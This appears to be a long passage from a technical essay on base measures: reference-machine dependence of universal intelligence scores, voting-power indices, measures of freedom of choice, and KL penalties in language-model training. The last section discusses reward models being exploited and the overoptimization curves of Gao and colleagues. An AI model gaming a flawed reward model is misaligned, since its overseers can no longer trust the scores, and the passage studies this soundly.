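$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c.$$

To run $U$'s programs on $V$, you put an interpreter for $U$ in front of them, which adds the same number of bits to every program. Running $V$'s programs on $U$ works the same way, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter. If $c$ is 1000 bits, a string of a billion patternless bits has nearly the same complexity on both machines.

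This is good enough for prediction. If you use a universal prior to predict a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a constant to this limit, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's usual practice of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

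However, an additive constant in program length is a multiplicative constant in weight. Ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand. The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted sum of rewards and lies between 0 and 1, so the invariance theorem guarantees only that

$$\Upsilon_V(\pi)\ge 2^{-c}\,\Upsilon_U(\pi).$$

Even if the interpreter were only ten bits long ($c=10$), which would be remarkably short, an agent that scores 0.9 on one machine could score as little as 0.0009 on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

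### Heaven, hell and dogma

Leike and Hutter show that the guarantee is that weak. They discount rewards and rescale them so that a policy's value in each environment lies between 0 and 1. Their definition of a universal prior includes any weighting that gives every computable environment some weight.

In one simple environment, the agent's first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. A universal prior can put 99.9% of its weight on this environment and divide the rest among all environments in the original proportions. Every deterministic agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. We can choose the environment so that AIXI's first action leads to hell. AIXI then scores below 0.001, even though it has the highest possible score on the original machine, while an agent that chooses its first action by tossing a coin scores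 about 0.5.

Here AIXI fails because its prior differs from the examiner's. A bad prior can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. For any computable policy $\pi$, such as always pressing the left button, one can define an environment that behaves just as the original prior predicts until the agent first deviates from $\pi$, and gives no reward after that. Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* gives this environment a weight of $1/2$ and multiplies all the original weights by $\varepsilon/2$.

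While the agent follows $\pi$, the threatening environment and the original prior predict the same observations, so no observation can change its belief in the threat. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it remains 99% sure that deviating leads to hell. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.0099, and the agent sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01. If $\pi$ predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same and does worse than random guessing. The threat fails only if the agent values nothing beyond the next reward.

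The best agent for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another, because the agent's prior can make it dogmatic about a terrible policy. Any computable policy $\pi$, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, because $\pi$ is also nearly optimal under a prior that is dogmatic about it.

A third construction gives the same score to all agents that have a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, and every program on the reference machine begins with $m$ bits that specify at which steps to swap the actions. All swap patterns have equal weight, so no action is better than any other on average.

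The invariance theorem helps with prediction because a predictor sees its mistakes. An agent learns only about the actions it takes, so a prior that discourages exploration can go uncorrected forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats this warning, with the dogmatic prior as its main example. One agent that is forced to explore eventually performs optimally on average, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But it has to try actions it believes are very likely to be disastrous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap where no action does any good.

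Accepting only comparisons that hold for every machine doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two deterministic policies act differently after some history that both can reach. An environment can replay that history and then give the first policy maximum reward forever and the second none, and another environment can do the reverse. Leike and Hutter use such environments to prove that no policy beats another in every environment. You can also rank the two policies in either order by putting nearly all the weight on one of these environments. Optimization power keeps the order of a single system's outcomes under every base measure, but changing the base measure can reverse the Legg-Hutter ranking of any two policies that can come to act differently.

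### Looking for a natural machine

These machines are obviously rigged, so it is tempting to insist on a natural one. One way to spell this out is to require short compilers, programs that let one machine run another's programs. Leike and Hutter give upper limits on the compiler lengths between an original machine $U$ and their rigged ones:

| Rigged machine | Extra bits to run it on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on it |
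|---|---|---|
| All policies equal for $m$ steps | $K(U)+K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic about $\pi$ | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up |

$K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ imitate itself. If the agent lives for a million steps, a limit on compiler length could exclude the machine in the first row, because the limit there is a million bits. Such a limit is much less effective against dogma. With $\varepsilon=1/1024$, the compiler in the last column needs only 10 bits. The other compiler can be short too, because "do nothing" has a short program on most machines.

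A stricter limit on compiler length would still require choosing a machine to measure from. Compiler lengths can show that two machines are far apart, but not which one is odd, so someone who started with the dogmatic machine could reject $U$ by the same test. As Leike and Hutter put it, the requirement just pushes the choice back to the reference machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. Even the probability of a single string depends drastically on the machine, so he looked for a natural distribution over all machines so that he could average over them. The distribution had to stay unchanged under random moves from machine to machine, where shorter compilers make a move more likely, but no such distribution exists.

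### Hibbard's finite version and a practical test

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already built a machine on which the program "1" runs one chosen environment and all other useful programs start with a long row of zeros. That environment therefore gets half the possible weight, and all others get almost none.

Hibbard also questions whether short programs should get more weight. In sequence prediction, the programs are candidate predictors, and shorter ones are better. In an intelligence test, they are the test environments, and longer programs tend to produce harder tests, which arguably deserve more weight. But weight can't keep increasing with length across infinitely many programs, because the weights eventually have to shrink towards zero.

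He therefore tried a finite list of deterministic machines whose number of internal states lies between two limits. Machines with the same number of states get equal weight, and larger machines can count for more than smaller ones. The lower limit prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score. Different machines can behave identically, so a behaviour gets extra weight if many machines produce it, which is the duplicate-button problem applied to environments.

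Equal weighting is useless if no environment ever returns to an earlier state, which Hibbard thinks is true of the physical universe because of the second law of thermodynamics. Each environment can be grouped with others that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent visits that state at most once, so it behaves identically across the group until it gets there, and every possible reward then comes up equally often. Every agent's score is therefore the average of the possible rewards, so if these are 0 and 1, AIXI and a stone both score 1/2.

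In such a collection of environments, the past gives no information about the future, so an agent has nothing to learn. A useful weighting has to favour environments where learning helps, and Hibbard suggests using the real world as a guide. He proposes environments written in an ordinary programming language, with numerical observations and limits on program length. Short programs that do arithmetic often respond to similar actions in similar ways, as physical objects do.

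Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accepted that bad reference machines exist and asked whether a simple one would give sensible results. They used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They generated programs at random, which makes short ones more common without computing $K$, and discarded those that ran too long. They then tested several learning agents in the resulting environments, usually with 10,000 samples per test.

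In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order. A random agent scored zero, followed by an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, then three increasingly refined learning algorithms. An approximation of AIXI scored highest. Shorter trials changed the position of the AIXI approximation, which learned slowly, but not the order of the others. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or swapping the places where it writes rewards and observations, made no qualitative difference.

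This is mildly reassuring, but all the variants are closely related to one machine. Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point and call for tests with other machines. They expect that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour agents good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents good with logical rules. If a complex machine is necessary, they would prefer one that resembles the real world, which is close to Hibbard's answer.

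Their test does limit rigging in one way. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of all rewards is reversed, so every environment has a twin with the opposite rewards and the same weight. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that does nothing, gains in one exactly what it loses in the other, so it scores zero whatever the choice of machine. But the rule doesn't settle comparisons between agents that respond to rewards in different ways.

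### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents by an election instead of numerical scores. Each environment counts as one vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. With finitely many environments, Arrow's impossibility theorem would rule out every reasonable way to combine the votes except letting one environment decide every comparison. With infinitely many, there are other ways, and each corresponds to an *ultrafilter*.

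An ultrafilter lists the sets of environments that are large enough to decide a comparison between two agents. Out of any set and its complement, exactly one is decisive. Adding environments to a decisive set keeps it decisive, and the overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive. These rules ensure that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They also let Alexander prove that if A beats A′ and B beats B′, then a team that acts like A when the first observation is an even number, and like B when it is odd, beats the corresponding team of A′ and B′. Legg-Hutter scores needn't have this property, because a large gain in a few environments can outweigh small losses in many.

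Alexander's method avoids numerical weights but still uses a base measure in effect, because giving each winning set a size of 1 and each losing set a size of 0 satisfies all three rules for probabilities from the first section. Different ultrafilters can disagree about which agent is more intelligent. Alexander regards this as an advantage, because there may be several kinds of intelligence. But the election can't be run in practice, because mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, and also that nobody can give an explicit example of one.

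The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging agents across many environments but reject using Occam's razor to weight those environments. They find "simplicity" too vague and know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real. They cite a recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning that justifies preferring simple hypotheses as a way to learn well, without assuming that the truth is simple.

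Kolmogorov complexity makes simplicity precise only after someone has chosen a machine, and how to make that choice is still vague. The second complaint is harder to answer. You could weight simple environments heavily to test whether an agent uses Occam's razor, even if you don't believe those environments are common, but the skill is worth testing only if it helps in the environments that agents will actually face.

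Dominitz and Manski prefer to keep every plausible possibility and start by ruling out any action that another matches or beats in every case. This can't help with the full set of computable environments, because no policy beats another in all of them. It becomes useful only if someone narrows the set, and they accept that the decision-maker has to specify the possibilities in advance.

### Agents and devices

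Simplicity can also be used to weight explanations of behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to describe a system. A *device* description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* description is a goal plus the assumption that the system pursues it fairly well. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a neural network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of all its weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

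Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over devices, and $M_g$ its probability averaged over goals. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

Both averages need weights, and Orseau and colleagues suggest $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the description on a reference machine. A device can be any program, including one that takes a goal and works out how to pursue it. Describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the description by at most $c$, the length of this planning program, so $M_d\ge 2^{-c}M_g$. The odds in favour of an agent can never exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long you watch, whereas in prediction more data make the constant unimportant. If the reference machine has a planner almost built in, so that $c=3$, the probability that the system is an agent cannot exceed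 8/9.

One remedy is to penalize devices for computing time as well as program length. But if agents' planning isn't penalized too, everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description, though the size of that correction is another choice.

Their experiments use uniform weights instead. A triangle moves around a grid with four balloons, each a possible goal. A device reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. Suppose the triangle is already heading right and takes five more steps across empty squares, straight towards the red balloon, while the other three balloons lie in the opposite direction. By their formulas, this walk has a probability of 1/56 under the average device, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 70%. With 99 other balloons in the opposite direction instead of three,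 the weight on the goal of reaching the red one falls from 1/4 to 1/100, and the probability of an agent drops to 12%.

### When a constant number of bits is tolerable

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that changes by at most a constant when the reference machine changes. It looks for a goal $U$ and beliefs $\zeta$ that are much simpler than any policy that would do as well. With $\zeta_0$ for the universal prior, the score of a policy $\pi$ is the largest value of

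$$\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U)\;-\;D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)$$

that any choice of $U$ and $\zeta$ gives. The minimum covers every policy $\pi'$ that achieves at least as much expected utility as $\pi$.

The two subtractions keep contrived goals and beliefs from inflating the score. Unlike MEG, this score gives a policy no credit for the goal of performing exactly its own actions, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy. The divergence term lowers the score when a policy is justified by dogmatic beliefs that depart too far from the universal prior.

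Kosoy notes that for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, this is essentially optimization power, with policies in place of outcomes and $2^{-K}$ as the base measure. The policies at least as good as $\pi$ form the target, and the shortest program that implements one of them accounts for much of the target's weight. Scoring policies instead of outcomes requires a base measure over policies, and the universal prior supplies one.

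Because this score is logarithmic, it is less sensitive to the choice of machine than Legg and Hutter's. Changing the machine can multiply a weight by $2^c$, which can move a Legg-Hutter score from one end of its scale to the other. The same factor shifts this score by only $c$ bits, on a scale with no upper limit. If one policy scores a million bits and another scores 5000, and a new machine can shift each score by at most 1000 bits, the first policy still scores higher on the new machine.

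For small systems, however, a shift of 1000 bits can be larger than the score itself. A policy is at least as good as itself, so its score can't exceed the length of its shortest program. A thermostat's rule, "heat when it is colder than 20 degrees", might take 50 bits on one machine and 1 bit on a machine with a built-in instruction for it, which would limit its score to at most 50 bits on the first and 1 bit on the second. The same is true of the door controller, the mouse and most of the grid-world agents that researchers use to test such measures.

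Even an impressive system gets a low score if its program is short. For example, a quite short program can play perfect Go by searching through every possible game, although it would never finish in practice. Kosoy has another version of the measure that also penalizes computing time and memory, so it can reward playing well with a feasible amount of computation. The score then also depends on how heavily it penalizes each resource.

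## Voting power and freedom of choice

Political scientists have used election records to check the base measure in an older score, the power of a voter. We have no comparable record of past environments to check a universal prior against. A voter is *decisive* if switching their vote would switch the outcome. How often that happens depends on how everyone else votes. As Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, indexes of voting power depend on a statistical model of voting, even though they may look like pure mathematics.

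### Two distributions over votes

The *Banzhaf index*, named after the American jurist John Banzhaf, is the probability that a voter is decisive when everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. Lionel Penrose had proposed essentially the same measure in 1946. The *Shapley-Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, is the probability that a voter's arrival completes a winning majority when voters join the yes side one at a time in random order.

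Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, showed that the Shapley-Shubik index is also a probability of being decisive, but with a different distribution over votes. Each voter independently votes yes with probability $p$, where $p$ is a shared approval rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To see why this gives the same number, suppose each voter arrives at a time drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If you arrive at time $p$, each other voter has independently arrived before you with probability $p$. The voters who arrive before you are therefore distributed like the other yes voters at approval rate $p$, and your arrival time is uniform, like the approval rate.

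Suppose a committee has one member with 3 votes and three members with 1 vote each, and a motion needs 4 votes to pass. The big voter is decisive unless all three small voters vote no. A small voter is decisive only if the big voter votes yes and the other two small voters vote no. With fair coins, the probabilities are

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=\tfrac78\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=\tfrac18.$$

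With a shared approval rate, they are

$$1-\int_0^1(1-p)^3\,dp=\tfrac34\quad\text{and}\quad\int_0^1 p(1-p)^2\,dp=\tfrac1{12}.$$

The big voter has seven times the power of a small one under the first distribution and nine times under the second.

This is the urn problem from the first section. Fair coins give every pattern of yes and no votes the same probability, while a uniform approval rate gives every *number* of yes votes the same probability. The big voter is decisive in seven of the eight patterns in which the three small voters can vote, but for only three of the four numbers of yes votes they can cast (0 to 3).

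In a large electorate, the two distributions give very different probabilities of being decisive. Suppose you and a million other people have one vote each, so that you are decisive when the others split evenly. With $n$ other voters, the probability of an even split is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ if they vote by flipping fair coins, which is about 1 in 1,250 here. If their approval rate is drawn from a uniform distribution, the probability is exactly $1/(n+1)$, or 1 in 1,000,001. The fair-coin result is also very sensitive to bias, since the probability falls to about 1 in $10^{90}$ if each coin comes up yes 51% of the time.

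### Judging the rule

Some facts about voting power hold under any probability distribution over how members vote. In the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Its voting power was therefore zero under every distribution.

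In any weighted system like this one, a voter with more votes is at least as likely to be decisive as one with fewer if the distribution treats all voters alike. Otherwise, the order can reverse. If the big voter in the committee always votes yes and the small voters always vote no, each small voter could pass every motion by switching to yes, while the big voter is never decisive.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, defend the coin model as a way to judge rules rather than predict votes. They define a priori power as the influence a voter has "by virtue of the rule", and distinguish it from the power a voter actually has given everyone's allegiances. In one of their illustrations, you gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if it doesn't. You know the council's rule but nothing about its members' views, and a member offers to sell you their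 vote. The most you should pay is £1 million times the member's probability of being decisive. In the 1958 Council, that is £312,500 for France's vote, £187,500 for Belgium's and nothing for Luxembourg's.

Knowing nothing about the members' views doesn't by itself single out fair coins, though, since a uniform approval rate could also represent ignorance. Dennis Leech, another defender of the coin model, bases it on rights instead of the principle of indifference. He argues that every voter has the right to vote either way, so every combination of votes should count once.

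Felsenthal and Machover also say that the two indexes measure different things. They regard the Banzhaf index as a measure of a voter's influence over the outcome, and the Shapley-Shubik index as an estimate of a voter's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. If they are right, choosing between the indexes means choosing what to measure as well as choosing a base measure. But anyone who accepts Straffin's reading can use either distribution to measure influence.

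Under the coin model, the powers of separate voters need not add up to the power of the bloc they form. France, West Germany and Belgium have Banzhaf powers of 0.3125, 0.3125 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.8125. If they agree to always vote together, their bloc has a power of only 0.75. Felsenthal and Machover therefore warn against adding the figures. The merger replaces three coins with one, so it changes the base measure as well as the list of voters.

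### Testing the coins

The coin model also makes a prediction about real elections, which Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested. Let $f$ be the probability density of one party's share of the vote in an electorate of $n$ people. The probability that a single vote is decisive is then about

$$\frac{f(1/2)}{n}.$$

If each voter flips a fair coin, the vote share is nearly always within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt n$ of one half, so $f(1/2)$ grows as $\sqrt n$ and the probability of a decisive vote shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. This model implies that large electorates have much closer elections than small ones, in percentage terms. If the typical percentage margin doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, the probability shrinks as $1/n$.

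Gelman and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for all fifty states in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, with the margin proportional to $n^\alpha$. The coin model predicts $\alpha=-0.5$, and margins unrelated to size would give 0. The best fit was −0.16. They repeated the test on elections to state legislatures, the US House and the US Senate, and on European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In each case $\alpha$ was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

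Their explanation is that voters don't decide independently. A recession or a scandal moves many people in the same direction, sometimes across a whole region or country. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its swings didn't cancel out as those of 38 independent Vermonts would. To test this explanation, they removed the national swing from each election and grouped congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The best-fitting $\alpha$ for these states was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin model predicts.

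The difference matters for how many votes each member of a union should have. Penrose argued that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million. If citizens vote by flipping fair coins, a citizen of the larger nation is a tenth as likely to decide how it votes, and ten times the votes compensates for this. If margins don't depend on size, the citizen is a hundredth as likely, and the larger nation needs a hundred times the votes. Gelman and colleagues estimate that the probability shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.9}$, which would give the larger nation 63 times the votes. They prefer making votes proportional to population because that is close to their estimate and easier to explain.

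The election data support the $1/n$ scaling that a uniform approval rate implies, but not the uniform distribution. If every approval rate were equally likely, the average gap between two parties would be 50 percentage points. A forecast gives a more realistic distribution. If a party is expected to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points, the density at an even split, $f(1/2)$, is about 10.6. One vote in an electorate of a million then has a 1 in 94,000 chance of being decisive, which is far from the value either index gives.

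This may not refute a measure that was only meant to judge rules. Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns. Nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes to make up for its predictable elections, for example. But they think a general rule should at least be right on average. They also have a good answer to Leech, which is that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For instance, a model in which neighbours tend to vote alike can be just as fair to each voter.

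This seems right when the purpose is to give the citizens of large and small states the same chance of affecting actual elections. Past elections are then evidence about the base measure, and they count against modeling votes as coin flips. Voting frequencies aren't needed to determine only what a rule permits, such as whether Luxembourg could ever be decisive. They also can't settle which distribution to use when comparing the size of two voters' influence while deliberately ignoring how people vote.

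The coin-flip model may do better in other settings. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people traded votes in supervised online chat rooms, designed to remove most outside political forces. Two standard indexes reflected the power of blocks of votes, while other indexes and simple proportionality did not. The chat rooms had no regional swings, so this result is compatible with the election data.

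### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists who try to measure freedom of choice have to compare menus of options, and no election returns can help them. The simplest method is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, called this principle naive, but proved that three plausible axioms leave no alternative. They assume a finite list of possible options and a transitive ranking of menus, and they require that:

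1. Any two menus with only one option each offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by their number of options. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the full proof, which swaps options one at a time. For example, the menus $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ tie. By the first axiom, $\{a\}$ ties with $\{c\}$, so by the third, $\{a,b\}$ ties with $\{c,b\}$. Similarly, $\{b\}$ ties with $\{d\}$, so $\{c,b\}$ ties with $\{c,d\}$, and therefore $\{a,b\}$ ties with $\{c,d\}$. The same method shows that any two menus of equal size tie. For menus of unequal size, $\{f,g\}$ is better than $\{f\}$ by the second axiom, and by the third this still holds when the same other options are added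 to both menus, so each extra option makes a menu strictly better.

Barberà and colleagues describe a later result by Pattanaik and Xu that allows infinite menus to be ranked by volume. In the cube factory example, suppose one customer can order any cube with a side of up to 0.5 feet, and another can order any cube with a side between 0.5 and 0.9 feet. The first has more freedom if we measure the range of side lengths (0.5 feet against 0.4), but the second has nearly five times as much if we measure the range of volumes.

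### A red train and a blue train

Suppose you can take a red train to work, and the railway adds a blue one that leaves at the same time and is identical except for its colour. If we measure freedom by counting options, your freedom has doubled. If you think the two trains together offer no more freedom than either alone, you reject the second axiom.

However, rejecting the second axiom isn't enough to let you say that the bus increases your freedom and the second train doesn't. You also have to give up the first or the third axiom, because those two alone imply that menus of equal size tie. They make $\{\text{red train, blue train}\}$ tie with $\{\text{bus, blue train}\}$, so if adding a second train adds nothing, adding a bus to a train adds nothing either. The third axiom is the natural one to drop, because how much the blue train adds depends on what is already on the menu.

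Giving options unequal weights doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. Barberà and colleagues report a result by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy in which a menu's freedom is the sum of its options' weights. If each train has a weight of 1/2 and the bus has a weight of 1, the two trains together tie with the bus, as they should. But if the blue train is cancelled, measured freedom falls by 1/2, although you can still travel exactly as before. Any positive weight for the blue train adds to the total even when the red train is available, and a weight of zero makes the blue train count for nothing even when it is the only train. Someone therefore has to group the options before counting them.

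The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a different formula, which measures freedom as the share of a given list of actions that a person is free to perform. The base measure here counts each action on the list equally. If the list contains taking the train and taking the bus, someone who is free to take only the train scores 1/2. If the list has separate entries for two colours of train, the same person scores 2/3, much as splitting states changed the results for POWER.

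### Grouping by similarity or by value

In *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a rule that takes similarity into account. According to Lahiri's *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2001), the rule satisfies the first of the original axioms and two conditions that refer to similarity. If the two trains are similar to each other but not to the bus, such a rule can treat the three vehicles as two options.

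A measure of freedom that discounts similar options requires someone to decide what counts as similar, and similarity often comes in degrees. Suppose trains leave every five minutes, and two trains count as similar if they leave no more than five minutes apart. Under a simple rule, adding an option increases freedom only if it is dissimilar to every option already available. If you start with the 9:00 train and add each later train in turn, up to the one at 21:00, your freedom never increases. But if you add the 21:00 train first, your freedom increases, and then adding the trains between in order changes nothing. The rule therefore assigns the same timetable different amounts of freedom depending on the order in which the trains are added. It works only if similar options form separate groups, with no chains of similar options connecting one group to another.

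Using distances instead of a yes-or-no relation doesn't obviously solve this. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) examined several ways to make a ranking sensitive to how different the options are, without referring to anyone's preferences. Each led to an impossibility result.

Other repairs do use preferences. The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom with the example of someone who wants to walk home from the office. He thought it absurd to say that this person has as much effective freedom when their only option is to hop home on one leg as when their only option is to walk. Ranking each menu by its best option avoids this result, but then having ten good options is no better than having only the best of them.

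Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed a middle course based on what any reasonable person might want. They count an option as significant if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. If no reasonable person cares about the colour of a train, adding a blue train to a menu with a red one doesn't increase freedom. But Barberà and colleagues show that this approach conflicts with the first axiom whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another. If they all prefer walking to hopping, adding walking to a menu of hopping increases freedom, while adding hopping to a menu of walking doesn't. The menu with both therefore offers more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone, so the two single-option menus can't offer equal freedom,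 as the axiom requires.

James Foster's rule uses the same set of reasonable preferences, but counts every conceivable option for which, under each of them, the menu contains something at least as good. The red train alone scores the same as both trains together, as we wanted. But if some reasonable people prefer trains and others prefer buses, a menu with only the red train scores 2, because it is as good as either train, while a menu with only the bus scores 1. The train appears to offer more freedom than the bus only because the list of conceivable options contains two colours of train, and Foster's rule still counts duplicates in that list.

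Most people seem to accept some form of counting anyway. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus in a survey about health care. A large majority ranked the menus' freedom consistently with rules based on menu size. When asked which menu was better overall, respondents more often considered the quality of the options, although the rules they followed varied a lot. One of the size-based rules ignores additions that are similar to existing options, so this result doesn't imply that people would count the blue train.

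## Divergence from a reference model in training and monitoring language models

A set of options has no built-in weights, so someone has to choose them, but a language model already assigns a probability to every possible reply. It writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. When developers train a model further, they can therefore use the original model as the reference distribution, and the KL divergence of the new model from the original measures how much training has changed its distribution over replies.

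### The penalty in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores alone may learn to exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

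$$\max_\pi\; E\big[r(x,y)-\beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This is Ortega and Braun's formula from the section on utility functions, with the reference model as the default, so the same trade-off applies. Halving a reply's weight in the reference has the same effect as lowering its reward by $\beta\ln 2$.

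For mathematics and coding, an automatic check often replaces the reward model and gives a reward of 1 to replies that pass and 0 to the rest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to passing replies. If one in eight of the reference model's replies passes, this restricted model diverges from the reference model by 3 bits. The paper also notes that some researchers have recently dropped the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

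### Choosing the best of n replies

A simpler way to optimize is to leave the model alone, sample $n$ replies, and keep the one with the highest reward. To find the divergence, let $u$ be the share of the reference distribution that scores below a given reply. If there are no ties and every single reply is very unlikely, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a reply from the reference model. The best of $n$ replies has the largest of $n$ such values, which is below $u$ with probability $u^n$ and so has density $nu^{n-1}$. Selection depends only on rank, so the divergence between the two distributions of $u$ is the whole divergence:

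$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n+(n-1)\,E[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step follows because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the largest of $n$ draws. For $n=1000$, the divergence is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits.

The optimization power of the same choice is $-\log_2(1-u)$, since $1-u$ is the share of replies at least as good. Its average is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right),$$

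which is 10.8 bits for $n=1000$. Two scores in "bits of optimization" therefore differ by 2.3 bits, although they describe the same choice and use the same reference. Much of the gap is there before any selection takes place. A single reply from the reference model has a divergence of zero, but its optimization power averages 1.44 bits, because some random draws happen to be good. Other divergences give other numbers again. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives bounds for several of them, and swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence turns 5.9 nats into 992.

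Researchers long quoted the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely replies, one good and one bad. The best of 1000 samples is almost certainly the good reply, so the divergence from the model is about 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.5. Increasing $n$ further cannot raise the divergence above 1 bit. The formula is accurate when the samples almost never repeat a reply, which is typical for essays but not for one-word answers.

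Grouping long texts by their conclusions has the same effect as shortening them. Suppose a model writes legal opinions that find for each side equally often, and the reward model always gives higher scores to those that find for the plaintiff. Choosing the best of 1000 opinions then gives a divergence of 8.5 bits if each text is a separate outcome, but 1 bit if only the verdict counts.

### How far the overoptimization curves hold

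In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this divergence to measure how hard developers have optimized a model. They wanted to know when further optimization against a flawed reward model starts to do harm. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimized against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

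The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the penalty's) depend on the method and on the proxy. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1/4$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 4 nats and returns to its starting value at 16 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

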